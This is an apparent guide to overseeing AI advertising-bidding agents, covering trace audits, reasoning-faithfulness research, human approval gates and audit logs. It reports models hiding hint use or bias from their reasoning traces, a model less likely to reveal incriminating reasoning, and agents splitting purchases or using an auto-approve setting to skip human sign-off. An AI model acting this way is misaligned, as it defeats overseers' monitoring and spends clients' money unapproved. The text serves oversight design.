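Test results apply to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, but kept the rule itself the same. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly the right amount, but with the new wording its average error was $8.70. It often used the strategy for a first-price auction, which with three bidders means bidding two thirds of the item's value, or $20 for a $30 item. GPT-5 bid correctly with both wordings, so an operator who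 tested the new prompt only on GPT-5 would have found no problem.

A deliberate change to the prompt can also have a large effect. When Wang added a rule about keeping 30% in cash in uncertain markets to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, the share of money in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points. An advertising agent might respond just as strongly to a new sentence about protecting the budget, and stop buying impressions that the retailer wants.

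The operator can test some changes without another 39-day trial by saving several hundred situations from shadow running and giving each one to the old and new versions several times. The repeats are necessary because a model may respond differently to the same situation, as Barton and colleagues found. If the old version's responses differ from each other 35% of the time, a 36% rate of difference between the two versions is no sign of a real change.

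The operator should weight each difference in the comparison by the money involved, since a single proposal to triple a budget matters more than fifty small bid adjustments. If the new version's spending decisions are clearly different, the operator should return it to shadow running and then to a small live budget. Vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the operator should lock the agent to an exact version if the vendor allows it. If the vendor doesn't, the operator should rerun the saved situations on a regular schedule.

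## How far the agent's written reasoning can be relied on

Tests measure how well an agent bids on average, but someone who has to judge a single bid usually turns to the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards a decision. A trace can mislead because the bid may not follow from the reasons in it, or because something else may have led the model to the bid.

Reviewers can still find an agent's written reasoning persuasive. Cai and colleagues had ten advertising experts score a bidding system's decisions and stated reasons as −1, 0 or 1. The system received a positive rating of 97%, and the team concluded that its output is "convincing enough".

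In the team's published example, the model recommended raising the bid factor by 15% because earlier increases had brought more visibility and clicks. An expert would probably accept that reason, even though nearly any higher bid brings more clicks. The increase is worthwhile only if the extra clicks justify the extra cost, and the text doesn't show whether 15% was a better choice than 5% or a cut. The team doesn't compare the ratings with the clicks each decision won, so the 97% measures only how persuasive the reasons were. A better test would have included some deliberately bad adjustments with equally fluent reasons, to see whether the experts rated them lower.

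### A bidding task with a right answer

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, tested models on a decision that a calculator can solve exactly. Each model saw a bid landscape, a short menu of possible bids with the estimated chance of winning at each. Ad platforms increasingly show advertisers such estimates. In a first-price auction, the best bid *b* for something worth *v* is the one with the largest expected profit:

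*p*(*b*) × (*v* − *b*)

Here *p*(*b*) is the chance of winning with that bid. Suppose the shoe retailer values a thousand impressions at $5 and sees this menu:

| Bid per thousand | Chance of winning | Profit per thousand won | Expected profit per thousand auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 20% | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| $2.50 | 35% | $2.50 | $0.88 |
| $3.00 | 52% | $2.00 | $1.04 |
| $3.50 | 62% | $1.50 | $0.93 |
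| $4.00 | 70% | $1.00 | $0.70 |

The retailer should bid $3.00. A bid of $4.00 wins more often but earns a third less.

The team tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen3, a small DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and Granite. The team built 216 menus of five or seven bids from the closing prices of eBay auctions for Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and another 216 from AuctionNet, the simulated advertising market. Each model saw every menu in three orders and so made 648 decisions per market. The prompt included the formula, so the model only had to multiply and compare.

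The team scored each bid on auctions it had not used to estimate the chances of winning. On the eBay menus, the calculator's bids earned on average 98% of the best possible profit, while random choices earned 71%. The main measure is the share of the calculator's lead that a model recovers by reasoning. The DeepSeek model's bids earned 77.5% of the best possible profit without reasoning and 95.0% with 768 tokens of reasoning, compared with 98.1% for the calculator's bids. Reasoning therefore recovered 17.5 points of the calculator's 20.6-point lead, or 85%.

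Software also searched each trace for the expected profits the model had written down, and sorted the wrong answers into four kinds. On the retailer's menu, they would look like this:

- The trace never reaches the expected profit for $3.00.
- An arithmetic mistake ranks another bid first, for example by giving $3.50 an expected profit of $1.13.
- The trace ranks $3.00 first but breaks off before the list is complete, and the model answers with another bid.
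- The list is complete and ranks $3.00 first, but the model still answers with another bid. The team calls this passing over the best option.

### Losses that come from the set-up

The limit on reasoning was one of two operator choices that caused much of the loss. To compare the models fairly, the team made each one reason for exactly 768 tokens, which was often too few to finish the list of bids. In one case, Qwen3-4B ranked the right bid first, ran out of tokens while calculating another option, and answered with the highest bid on the menu. With more tokens, the model continued the same reasoning to the end of the list and chose correctly.

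The other was that the software asked for the letter of the chosen option while the model was still reasoning, before the marker that normally ends a trace. This affected Phi-4-mini most. When its traces stated a choice, that choice was right 94% of the time, but the letter the software recorded was right only 55% of the time. A reviewer reading those traces would have approved most of them while the system placed different bids. Inserting the end marker before asking for the answer largely solved the problem.

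The table shows how much of the calculator's lead each model recovered on the eBay menus.

| Model | 768 tokens | 768 tokens, end marker first | Stopping by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (8 billion) | 85% | 91% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 66% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| Granite (8 billion) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

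In the last column, Granite had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which it never reached. The others had 4,096 and rarely needed them all.

Limiting the reasoning saves very little money. When the Qwen and DeepSeek models were allowed to finish reasoning, each decision cost between half a cent and just over one cent, which is trivial for a bid that applies to a whole campaign. By comparison, if the retailer enters 100,000 auctions an hour, bidding $4.00 instead of $3.00 costs it $34 an hour.

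Asking for a tidier trace can also backfire. Telling Qwen3-8B to end by listing every option's expected profit reduced the share recovered at 768 tokens from 66% to 44%, mostly because the longer lists no longer fit.

### Passing over the best bid

Some errors remained after the team corrected the readout. For the Qwen models, unfinished traces still accounted for most of the loss at 768 tokens. For Phi-4-mini and Granite, around 60% of the loss came from not choosing the option that ranked first by their own figures. Arithmetic errors caused at most 8% of the loss for five of the models and about a quarter for Granite.

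Granite is the clearest case of a fault in the model, because it stopped by itself after about 560 tokens and still recovered only 72% of the lead. More than half of what it lost came from passing over the best option. In those cases it chose the wrong bid despite calculating correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have missed the mistakes.

On the eBay menus, the Qwen and DeepSeek models also favoured the highest bid when they answered wrongly. It made up 40% to 48% of their wrong answers, compared with about 18% if they had picked wrong options at random. The options were listed in random order, so their position doesn't explain this. But Phi-4-mini and Granite showed little of this pattern under the original readout, and on AuctionNet the DeepSeek model chose the highest bid in only 21% of its wrong answers.

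At 768 tokens, wrong answers on the eBay menus cost between 7% and 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, more than half of this loss came from choosing the highest bid. Models that made more errors did not necessarily lose more profit. Granite gave twice as many wrong answers as Qwen3-14B but lost 7% of the profit, compared with 17% for Qwen3-14B.

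The Qwen and DeepSeek models nearly matched the calculator when they could finish reasoning, so these losses shouldn't be taken as typical of the models. An operator who cuts reasoning short to save a fraction of a cent risks losses like these.

Sellers gain from the agent's tendency to bid high. On the retailer's menu, bidding $4.00 instead of $3.00 raises the publisher's expected revenue from $1.56 to $2.80 per thousand auctions. A platform that supplies the bidding agent and also sells the impressions would therefore have little reason to correct this tendency. A test under second-price rules wouldn't reveal the problem, because every bid on these menus was below the item's value, so the highest would have been the best choice in a second-price auction.

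### An automatic audit

The models wrote down their figures, so software can check whether a bid agrees with them. Khaleti and colleagues wrote a program that finds each mention of an option in a trace and takes the last result written near it as that option's expected profit. The program flags the bid if the agent didn't choose the option with the largest figure. Flagging doesn't require a calculator, though in the experiments the calculator's bid then replaced each flagged one.

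The next table compares this rule with other ways of choosing which 20% of bids to replace. It gives the average share of the calculator's lead that the six models recovered at 768 tokens with the original readout.

| Rule for flagging 20% of bids | eBay | AuctionNet |
|---|---|---|
| Answer disagrees with the trace's figures | 89% | 88% |
| Model least confident in its answer | 81% | 81% |
| List of options unfinished | 78% | 79% |
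| Random choice | 74% | 76% |
| No bids flagged | 67% | 70% |

Even random flagging helps, because the calculator's bids are better than the models' on average. The audit's benefit should therefore be measured against random flagging (a 15-point gain on eBay), not against no flagging (a 22-point gain).

Flagging every disagreement (18% to 57% of the eBay bids, depending on the model) raised the share recovered to between 84% and 100%. Between 58% and 89% of the flagged answers were wrong, and the audit found 53% to 88% of all wrong answers. The program's settings also worked unchanged on AuctionNet, which suggests they don't depend on one market.

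Recovering the profit depends on a calculator to supply the replacement bids, and an operator with a reliable calculator could use it for every bid. Khaleti and colleagues reply that real decisions involve things a calculator can't weigh, such as a brand's goals, and that a company using a vendor's agent may be able to read the agent's reasoning but not replace the agent. In those cases a person has to decide what to do with a flagged bid. The study doesn't measure how well people would do this or what their time would cost.

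The audit also misses any error that affects both the figures and the answer. If the agent's arithmetic wrongly ranks $3.50 as the best bid and the agent bids $3.50, the bid matches the figures, so the audit finds no discrepancy. The same happens if the win rates are a month old or the shoes are out of stock.

The most important limitation is that the team tested no frontier models. In the controlled auctions described earlier, several newer models missed the right bid by only a few cents, so they would probably make few mistakes on a five-line menu. An audit is less useful when errors are rare. If an agent chose wrongly in 1% of cases and the program wrongly flagged 5% of its good bids, more than four in five flags would be false alarms. Frontier models may still make such mistakes in larger decisions, but nobody has shown that the audit works on those decisions.

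Operators may also be unable to run this audit on commercial models. Anthropic returns a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw text, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, a different model writes the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that developers similarly get only the final output unless they ask for a summary. A summary might leave out the figures the audit needs.

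The operator could require the agent to submit its options and figures in a fixed form with each bid. Ordinary code could then repeat the arithmetic and check that the bid matches the best figure. This would catch inconsistent bids, but the agent would be filling in the form for the checker, and what it writes might differ from the reasoning that produced the bid.

### Whether a trace gives the real reasons

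An agent's bid can match every figure in its reasoning trace and still have another cause. Researchers call a trace faithful if it includes all the factors that mattered to the model's answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues review the evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) and conclude that traces often fall short of this standard.

In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question to see whether the model mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

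Suppose a publisher mentions in its offer to the retailer that most buyers bid $4.00. The agent might choose $4.00 for that reason and then write a calculation to support it, and the audit would find no disagreement between the calculation and the bid.

These rates come from models released in early 2025, and they depend on the test. Another study that Barez and colleagues cite found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. Planted hints are artificial, but omissions also occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found more unfaithful traces without hints, as well as cases in which the trace gave no false reason but a reader still couldn't have predicted the model's action from it.

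In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to spending. They gave seven models pairs of applications for loans, jobs and university places, with the two applications in each pair differing in one respect. They looked for details that changed the models' decisions but that the models rarely cited as a reason.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It presented the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religious detail changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time.

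A reviewer who read a few dozen traces would almost certainly miss an effect as small as 3.7 points. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with the explanation for a nearly identical case. A slight preference for well-known publishers or formally written offers could be just as hard to detect.

Reading a trace closely doesn't reliably show which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model suspected an error looked almost alike, but one had no effect on the probability of reaching that answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

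Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Even the best performed far below what was possible. Specially trained models did better on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a correct answer. The experiment used small models on mathematics, and the readers were models rather than people, but it suggests that a trace is more useful for investigating a known mistake than for confirming that a good decision had good reasons.

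*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how faithful a reasoning trace was and whether the answer was right. An agent may faithfully describe how it reached a bad decision, or leave out its reasons for a good one. The study also found that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was more uncertain. If the same holds for bidding, traces are least dependable for the difficult bids that a reviewer most wants to understand.

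### Where traces are still useful

Some researchers argue that a trace is more dependable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies how task difficulty affects whether the written steps influence the answer. The bid-landscape results fit this view. Most of the small models did little better than chance without reasoning, but nearly matched the calculator when they could write out every option. Their calculations clearly helped produce the bids, which is probably why the audit works. A stronger model might solve the same menu without writing anything, so its trace would be weaker evidence of how it chose.

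An incomplete trace can still give a warning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors reading the reasoning detected problems far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning made detection easier. This is a good reason to keep reading traces where they are available, but the advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the trace.

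The operator should therefore act immediately if the agent writes in its trace that it is ignoring the price limit. The operator still has to check the price when the trace doesn't mention the limit. The table applies these rules to the retailer's agent, assuming the operator has kept the traces.

| Question | What the trace contributes | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bid match the agent's own figures? | The figures, if the agent wrote them down | A program that compares them with the bid |
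| Is the arithmetic right? | The working | A calculator |
| Did the agent misread the brief or the stock list? | Often the misread line or number | The original document |
| Are the value and the win rates accurate? | Only the numbers the agent used | Shop orders and recent auction records |
| Did a seller's wording influence the bid? | Possibly an admission | Repeated runs with the wording changed |
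| Did the purchase make money? | Nothing | Sales in regions with and without the ads |

Running the agent repeatedly on the same offer is the most direct way to look for a hidden influence, and it requires no purchases. Suppose the agent accepts a well-known publisher's offer at $6 per thousand impressions and gives the quality of the audience as its reason. The retailer can submit the same offer many times, half with the publisher's real name and half with an invented one. If the agent accepts about half of such offers, 100 runs of each version would usually reveal a difference of 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference as small as the 3.7 points in the loan decisions would take nearly 3,000 runs of each.

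## Human approval before money moves

An operator can ask the agent about the same offer a hundred times before buying anything, but someone still has to decide whether to buy. For a person to make that decision, the system needs an approval gate, which blocks an action until an authorized person has accepted that exact action. Brinsa suggests testing a company's claim to have an approval gate by asking whether a campaign can go live before the person approves it, since an approval step that allows this doesn't block unapproved actions.

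### What makes a gate real

Suppose the agent proposes raising the shoe retailer's daily budget on Google from $10,000 to $12,000. A reviewer who sees only "increase budget by 20% to capture weekend demand" can't judge the risk. Google may charge up to twice the daily budget in a day, so the most the retailer could pay over the weekend rises from $40,000 to $48,000. The request should state the $48,000 figure, along with the campaigns, dates, audience and maximum bid.

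It should also show where each price came from. According to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*, IAB Tech Lab has added a field to its agent software that records the origin of every price in a negotiation, so operators can stop agents from making up floor prices.

The approval should cover only that configuration. As with AP2's mandates, software can use a hash to check that the request hasn't changed since the person accepted it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes a record that ties a named person's approval to one exact action.

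A material change then needs fresh approval. For the retailer, this would include a new seller, audience or landing page, and any increase in the worst-case cost beyond a small tolerance. The software has to compare each change with the approved version, not the latest one. If it used the latest version and a tolerance of 10%, an agent that raised a $10,000 budget by 5% a day would reach almost $19,800 after two weeks without new approval.

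The agent must also be unable to bypass human approval. In IAB Tech Lab's *Bookings API*, the request that submits a campaign brief has an optional setting called "auto_approve", which is off by default. IAB Tech Lab's *Booking Flow* shows that when the setting is on, the software approves every recommendation and books the deals. An agent that can submit the brief could therefore skip this step, unless the operator's gateway rejects requests that use the setting.

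Approval requests can also go to another agent instead of a person. Simulmedia's *Approve orders*, a guide for companies selling television advertising, explains that a seller's own agent can work through the approval queue. The log records who made each decision, so sellers who believe that people approve every order should check it. PubMatic makes this substitution harder. Its approvers have to identify themselves with a one-time passcode, according to *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026).

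If nobody answers an approval request, the system should treat it as refused. In the software described in IAB Tech Lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop*, a request expires after 24 hours by default, and nobody can approve it after that. An expiry time also prevents someone from accepting last week's price.

### What people approve instead of bids

Nobody can review individual bids, but people can approve the range within which the agent may set a budget, or the plan for dividing a month's money between campaigns. After that, they need to see only proposals that fall outside the range or the plan.

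The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard for agents that buy advertising, works roughly like this. Rijo describes the steps:

1. The buyer registers a plan with a separate governance agent. The plan states the total budget and how much of it the buying agent may move without asking.
2. Before each purchase, the buying agent sends the governance agent the full request it intends to make.
3. The governance agent approves the request, denies it or attaches conditions. If the purchase exceeds the buying agent's authority, it waits for a person.
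4. The seller runs its own check, so the buyer cannot skip the earlier ones.

In AdCP's example, an agent working on a $50,000 campaign may move $5,000 between sellers and spend up to $20,000 per purchase. It proposes a $25,000 television purchase, which is over its limit, and a person approves it on the condition that the seller reports delivery every week.

According to AdCP's software documentation, the governance agent can include a confidence level with each finding. This suggests that some findings may be judgements rather than calculations, so ordinary code should check the $20,000 limit.

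### Setting the threshold

Companies and governments have long set thresholds like this for their employees. Under a 1994 law, US officials could make purchases of up to $2,500 without competitive quotes, and Rijo reports that a 2025 rule raised the limit to $15,000. The law firm Loeb & Loeb recommends a similar approach for agents, and its *When the Ad Writes Itself* compares an agent's authority with that of an agency buying on an advertiser's behalf.

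A single amount treats a familiar seller and a new one alike, and takes no account of whether the retailer can cancel. All three considerations fit into one rule. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *A* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal is bad, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *A* is the amount, *s* is the share of that amount the retailer couldn't get back, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a five-minute review costs $5 and the reviewer catches 70% of bad proposals.

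| Proposal | Chance it is bad | Share lost | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar seller, no cancellation | 2% | 100% | $360 |
| New seller, no cancellation | 10% | 100% | $70 |
| Familiar seller, cancellable after a tenth is spent | 2% | 10% | $3,600 |

The percentages are illustrative, but an operator can estimate real ones from shadow running. The rule leaves out the cost of delay and of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and including either would raise the threshold. It also covers only financial losses, whereas AdCP requires a person to review every decision in plans for housing, lending, employment or pharmaceutical advertising, whatever the amount, because a mistake involving little money can still do serious harm there.

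Splitting a purchase can defeat any threshold that applies to single transactions. AdCP's example agent has a $20,000 limit, so it needs approval for a $25,000 purchase but not for two purchases of $12,500. An agent that keeps notes on which requests went through quickly may learn to make smaller ones without intending to deceive anyone. US law forbids officials to split a purchase to stay under a threshold, but for an agent it is better to have software add up the purchases. The software could apply the threshold to the total bought from the same seller over seven days.

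That doesn't catch an agent that spreads its purchases across many sellers. If the retailer's agent made 180 purchases a day of just under $360 each, it would commit almost $65,000 without anyone reviewing it. The retailer also needs a daily limit on total unreviewed spending, perhaps $2,000, after which a person must approve every purchase, however small.

### How much reviewing one person can do

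If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and a person takes five minutes to review each one, the reviews take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Reviewing one in ten takes an hour and 40 minutes. This is worthwhile only if the system picks out the proposals most likely to be bad, since a random tenth would contain on average only a tenth of the bad ones.

A few random checks below the threshold are still useful because they show what gets through. Adding five of the other 180 proposals each day brings the reviewer's work to just over two hours. If the reviewer finds no errors in 150 such checks over a month, the error rate among small proposals is probably below 2%.

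Some products let people approve in batches to reduce the work. PubMatic's *Our Deal Management Agent* describes a tool that summarizes several deals and activates them all after a single approval. The reviewer clicks less but still has as much to read, and may not notice how much the deals cost together. IAB Tech Lab's booking software also has a command that approves everything at once. Its documentation lists a total cost among the details the software provides after booking, but not among those it provides before, so the reviewer may have to add up the prices.

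### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

People tend to accept an automated system's proposals even when they have the information to see that they are wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias and have found it in pilots, doctors and others. Habit makes the bias worse. If 98% of an agent's proposals are good, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time, and the approval record looks normal.

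Evidence on people who review advertising agents is limited and mostly indirect. In an August 2026 survey reported in PPC Land's *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (2026), 33% of advertising professionals said a clear explanation makes them act on an AI recommendation, more than gave any other answer. But a language model can explain a bad decision as clearly as a good one. Among respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, most of them British, only 22% were very confident that they could judge whether an AI was making the right campaign decisions.

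An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals by planting some in the queue and using software to block any that are approved. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the measured catch rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. If the reviewer catches only four, *d* in the formula falls to about 20%, and reviewing a familiar seller's offer is worthwhile only above $1,250. For smaller offers, the retailer would be relying on its spending caps.

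The layout of the request may also help. The reviewer could first see the seller, the amount and last month's price, then enter the highest acceptable price, and only then see the agent's argument. This is a sensible precaution, but it has not been proven to work.

A second agent can screen proposals before a person sees them. Brinsa reports that Elizabeth Harden of the agency group WPP Media described an arrangement in which one agent builds campaigns, another handles governance and a person gives final approval. Brinsa advises testing which errors the second agent catches, because both agents may misread the objective in the same way.

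### What advertisers and agencies say

The August survey is the most detailed evidence on how much authority advertisers want to give AI. The research firm NewtonX questioned 500 marketing and advertising professionals at mid-sized and large organizations in May and June 2026, on behalf of StackAdapt, which sells ad-buying software. (The total of 687 in StackAdapt's *The AI Delegation Gap report* includes 187 of its own customers, whom it surveyed separately.) PPC Land gives these results:

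| What the AI does | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Recommends actions while people decide | 90% |
| Prepares actions for a person to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
| Operates autonomously after proving its performance | 50% |

As PPC Land reports them, these statements don't mention budgets, so agreeing with them doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let an agent spend money. The answers about current use are more relevant, since 77% of respondents use AI for reporting but only 40% use it for budgeting and bidding. Budget allocation is also among the decisions that marketers keep under the strongest human oversight, according to Martechvibe's *91% of Marketers Use AI, But Only 50% Trust it to Act*. In a separate study by Amazon Ads, 41% of small and medium-sized businesses wanted to keep people involved in budget allocation, while 54% wanted a person to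 give final approval to advertisements.

The people most likely to be responsible for approving an agent's spending are the most cautious about autonomy. About 34% of those who run campaigns themselves accepted autonomous operation, compared with about 58% of strategic decision-makers.

In survey figures published by PPC Land, 47% of marketers in North America and about 60% elsewhere act on platforms' AI recommendations "often" or "almost always". The headline figure of 6% makes advertisers sound more sceptical than they are because it counts only those who answered "almost always". Only 22% had deliberately chosen most of the automated features running in their accounts. The rest had accepted at least some of the platform's defaults without review, or didn't know which features were on. A company could therefore insist on approving every purchase its own agent makes while platform automation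 that nobody approved changes its bids.

These answers are self-reported, 60% of them come from North America, and StackAdapt benefits from the finding that advertisers want help but not full autonomy. Still, agencies and advertisers have said similar things in public. Digiday reports that the agency OMD saw potential for agents to make optimization decisions in the second half of 2026, with a person still signing off. The drug company Bayer caps spending and requires people to approve any change an agent recommends. Hyundai's marketing chief told Digiday that he didn't think anyone had let an agent "take the wheel" on investment. In Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, an executive at the agency KSM Media explained the fear behind such rules by asking whether an agent would "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend".

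Most of these are policy statements and don't show that the software enforces the policies. Some vendors describe stricter technical limits. According to Rijo, Yahoo's buying platform lets agents carry out changes only with a user's approval. Rijo also reports that Fluency, which says it manages $3 billion a year in media spending, doesn't let language models execute anything and leaves spending to rule-based software.

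### Approval in the industry's standards

IAB Tech Lab publishes its agent standards and open-source software as the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). IAB Tech Lab lists human approval before spending among the functions AAMP shares with AdCP, according to PPC Land's *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*. The Desk (2026) reports that version 2.3, released in July 2026, requires human approval for spending outside set value thresholds.

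IAB Tech Lab's documentation is inconsistent about whether human approval is required. The *Buyer Guide Overview* promises that no money is committed without explicit sign-off, but *Ad Buyer Agent* calls the same step an "optional approval checkpoint". The guide also describes a shorter route that finds inventory and books a single deal directly, without mentioning an approval step. An operator should test whether that route requires sign-off before relying on the promise.

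The default settings vary with the decision:

| Decision | Approval by default |
|---|---|
| Booking a campaign's recommended deals | On |
| Moving money between channels during a campaign | Off |
| Checking that the buyer has approved the seller as a vendor | Off |
| Accepting a buyer's proposal, on the seller's side | Off until the seller enables it |

IAB Tech Lab's *Budget Pacing* explains that the software can apply its own proposals to move money unless the operator enables approval. According to Rijo, each proposal can move at most 30% of the total budget. In a $150,000 campaign, that is $45,000, and three such moves could shift 90% of the budget. Even without exceeding the approved total, these moves could divide the money in a way that nobody would have accepted.

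If the operator turns on enforcement but forgets to enter the access key, the software skips the vendor check and only logs a warning, according to IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Diligence Platform*. A test would quickly reveal this weakness. If the key is present but the approval service is unreachable, the software stops the purchase. Stopping the purchase is safer in both cases.

Version 3.0 is still a draft. Its main part, OpenProposal, sets a common format for sellers' offers. Rijo (2026) counts 71 fields in it. Only three, covering the deadline for materials, holds on inventory and guaranteed results, need the seller's agreement if the buyer wants something outside the published options. The buyer's agent can settle the rest alone, including the budget and dates within the seller's limits. Negotiating by email gave people days to notice a mistake. If agents settle offers in seconds, the buyer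 needs a human approval step to provide time to catch mistakes.

### Whether to require approval for everything

Harden argues that no task should be fully autonomous, and having a person review every proposal before money is spent has advantages. There is no spending threshold for the operator to set wrongly or for the agent to evade by splitting purchases. The reviewer may notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an advertisement for running shoes beside news of a fatal marathon accident. While an agent is new and makes ten proposals a day, reviewing them all takes 50 minutes, and the rejections show the operator where the agent goes wrong.

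At 200 proposals a day, the same rule makes review less careful. Two reviewers working eight hours each couldn't finish without reading faster, and the $9,000 proposal would get as little attention as the $9 one. Brinsa adds that if checking an agent's work takes longer than doing the task by hand, the operator has to subtract that time from whatever the agent saves.

Delay can cost more than the mistakes that reviewers would catch. Suppose the agent learns at 6 p.m. on Friday that the shoes have sold out, while the campaign is spending $200 an hour. If pausing the campaign requires approval and nobody reviews the request until 9 a.m. on Monday, the retailer wastes $12,600. Pauses and budget cuts should therefore take effect without approval.

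For proposals that spend more, the retailer can start by requiring approval for all of them, then relax that rule based on its own records. AdCP has modes that record what a threshold would have blocked without blocking anything. After a few weeks, the retailer could compare that record with the proposals its reviewers rejected. If the reviewers rejected several proposals that the threshold would have let through, the threshold is too high or the agent isn't ready to spend without approval.

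## Records, review afterwards and responsibility

When the retailer lets the agent buy without approval, people see its decisions only after it has committed the money. They then need an audit trail, a tamper-evident record that lets someone reconstruct a decision, its inputs and its effects.

Suppose the retailer has $6,000 for the day in the market from the pacing example, where a multiplier of 0.5 spends $250 an hour and the budget lasts until midnight. One Tuesday the money runs out at 9:45 a.m. The audit trail holds this entry for the agent's last change:

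| Field | Entry for 5:00 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Mandate in force | Version 12: adjust the multiplier up to 1; spend at most $6,000 a day and $500 an hour |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt version 31 |
| Data seen | Spending report showing $250, last updated at 1:00 a.m. |
| Reasoning trace | Only $250 spent in five hours, so demand is weak and bids should rise |
| Proposed action | Raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 |
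| Executed action | Multiplier set to 1, confirmed by the bidding software |
| Limits applied | Daily ceiling: passed. Maximum bid: passed |
| Approver | None required |
| Charge | $4,750 between 5:00 and 9:45 a.m. |

Without the mandate, an investigator could see what the agent did but not whether it had permission. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the same problem for banks, which may see a shopping agent's payment but not what the shopper authorized. The mandate should also list the decisions the agent may make because, as Wagman argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), authorization to spend does not include authorization to judge.

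The entry has to store the figures the agent saw, because the platform may correct its report later. It also needs the time the platform last updated the report. The data was already four hours old when the agent downloaded this report at 5:00, so a log with only the download time would make it look current. The entry also needs a separate result for each limit, so that a reviewer can see if a check is missing.

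Recording all this for every bid would be impractical, so the full entry is for the agent's own actions. The autobidder's bids can go in a compact log that refers to the full entry by number.

### Keeping the record outside the agent

An agent's own log can be inaccurate. If a request to lower the budget fails because of a network error, the agent may still record that it lowered the budget, and a manipulated agent could omit a purchase. The gateway should write the log instead, because every request and reply passes through it. The agent should not have permission to edit the log.

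Software can make later changes to the log visible by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could hide a change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the operator should send the latest hash every day to someone outside the company, such as its accountant.

The gateway still can't determine the platform's final charge. On Display & Video 360, Google's platform for large buyers, a campaign that spends very fast can exceed its budget because Google records some costs late, according to Google's *Overdelivery on your insertion order budget*. Google credits the excess at the end of the month, but not any markup added by a partner such as an agency. If the campaign overspends by $3,000 and the agency charges a 10% markup, the retailer gets a $3,000 credit but may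 still owe the agency $300.

Credits can also arrive long after the charge. Google's *Understanding credits and adjustments to your account* explains that a credit for invalid clicks, such as those from bots, comes with the original invoice number and month. Software should match the credit to that month. If a credit for October is recorded in December, when it arrives, October's advertising will look too expensive and December's too cheap.

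### Tracing the lost morning

The investigator checks the data first. By 5 a.m. the campaign had spent $1,250, as planned, but the report had stopped updating at 1 a.m. and still showed $250. With current figures, the agent would have had no reason to change anything.

Reviewers can then check whether the multiplier was a sensible response to the figures the agent had. Those figures showed $5,750 left for 19 hours, or about $303 an hour. Ordinary pacing software with data from past auctions on spending at each multiplier would have chosen about 0.55. At that multiplier the money would have lasted until about 8:40 p.m., so the stale report explains only a small part of the damage. The agent treated the low figure as a sign of weak demand and went straight to the maximum multiplier, which results in spending of $1,000 an hour.

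The investigator then compares the mandate with the limits the gateway applied. The mandate includes an hourly cap of $500, but the gateway did not apply it because an employee had left it out when moving the campaign to a new configuration a week earlier.

The retailer didn't exceed its budget, but it won impressions worth $14,500 instead of $24,000. With the hourly cap in place, it would still have had $2,250 at 9:45. If someone had corrected the multiplier then, the day's purchases would have been worth about $21,300.

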